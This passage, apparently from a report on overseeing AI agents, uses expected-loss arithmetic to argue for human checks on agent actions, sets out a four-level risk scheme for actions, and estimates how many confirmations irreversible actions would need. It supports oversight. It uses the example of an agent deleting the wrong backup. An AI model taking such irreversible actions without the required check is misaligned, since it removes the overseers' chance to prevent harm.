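v × h × D > k.

If an agent is about to delete a backup, and there is a 1% chance that it is the wrong one and that deleting it would cause a loss of 5,000, the expected loss is 50. A reviewer who catches 60% of such mistakes prevents 30 of that loss on average, so a check that costs 5 is worth making. This calculation doesn't include the agent's chance of completing the task, so the check can be worth making even when that chance is 97% and the success trigger doesn't fire.

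Younesi sorts actions into four levels by how far their effects reach and how easily someone can undo them. The lowest level covers reading, such as a calendar search. The second covers small changes that are easy to reverse, such as an unsent draft. The third covers actions with effects outside the user's own files, such as an email to a customer, and the highest covers permanent deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. The level depends on the details of the action as well as the tool, since the same command may delete one draft or a whole mailbox. StepGate requires more confidence before it lets the small model take a riskier action, but Younesi adds that low uncertainty never counts as permission.

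Some commercial agents already have such rules. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

Limiting confirmations to irreversible actions also reduces their number. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, 1,000 runs of 40 actions each would still produce about 320 confirmations, which would take more than ten hours to review at two minutes each. An operator may need to block some of these actions or delay them long enough for someone to cancel. A success trigger can wait a few steps for the agent to finish an edit, but a person has to check an irreversible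 action, such as a permanent deletion, before the agent takes it.
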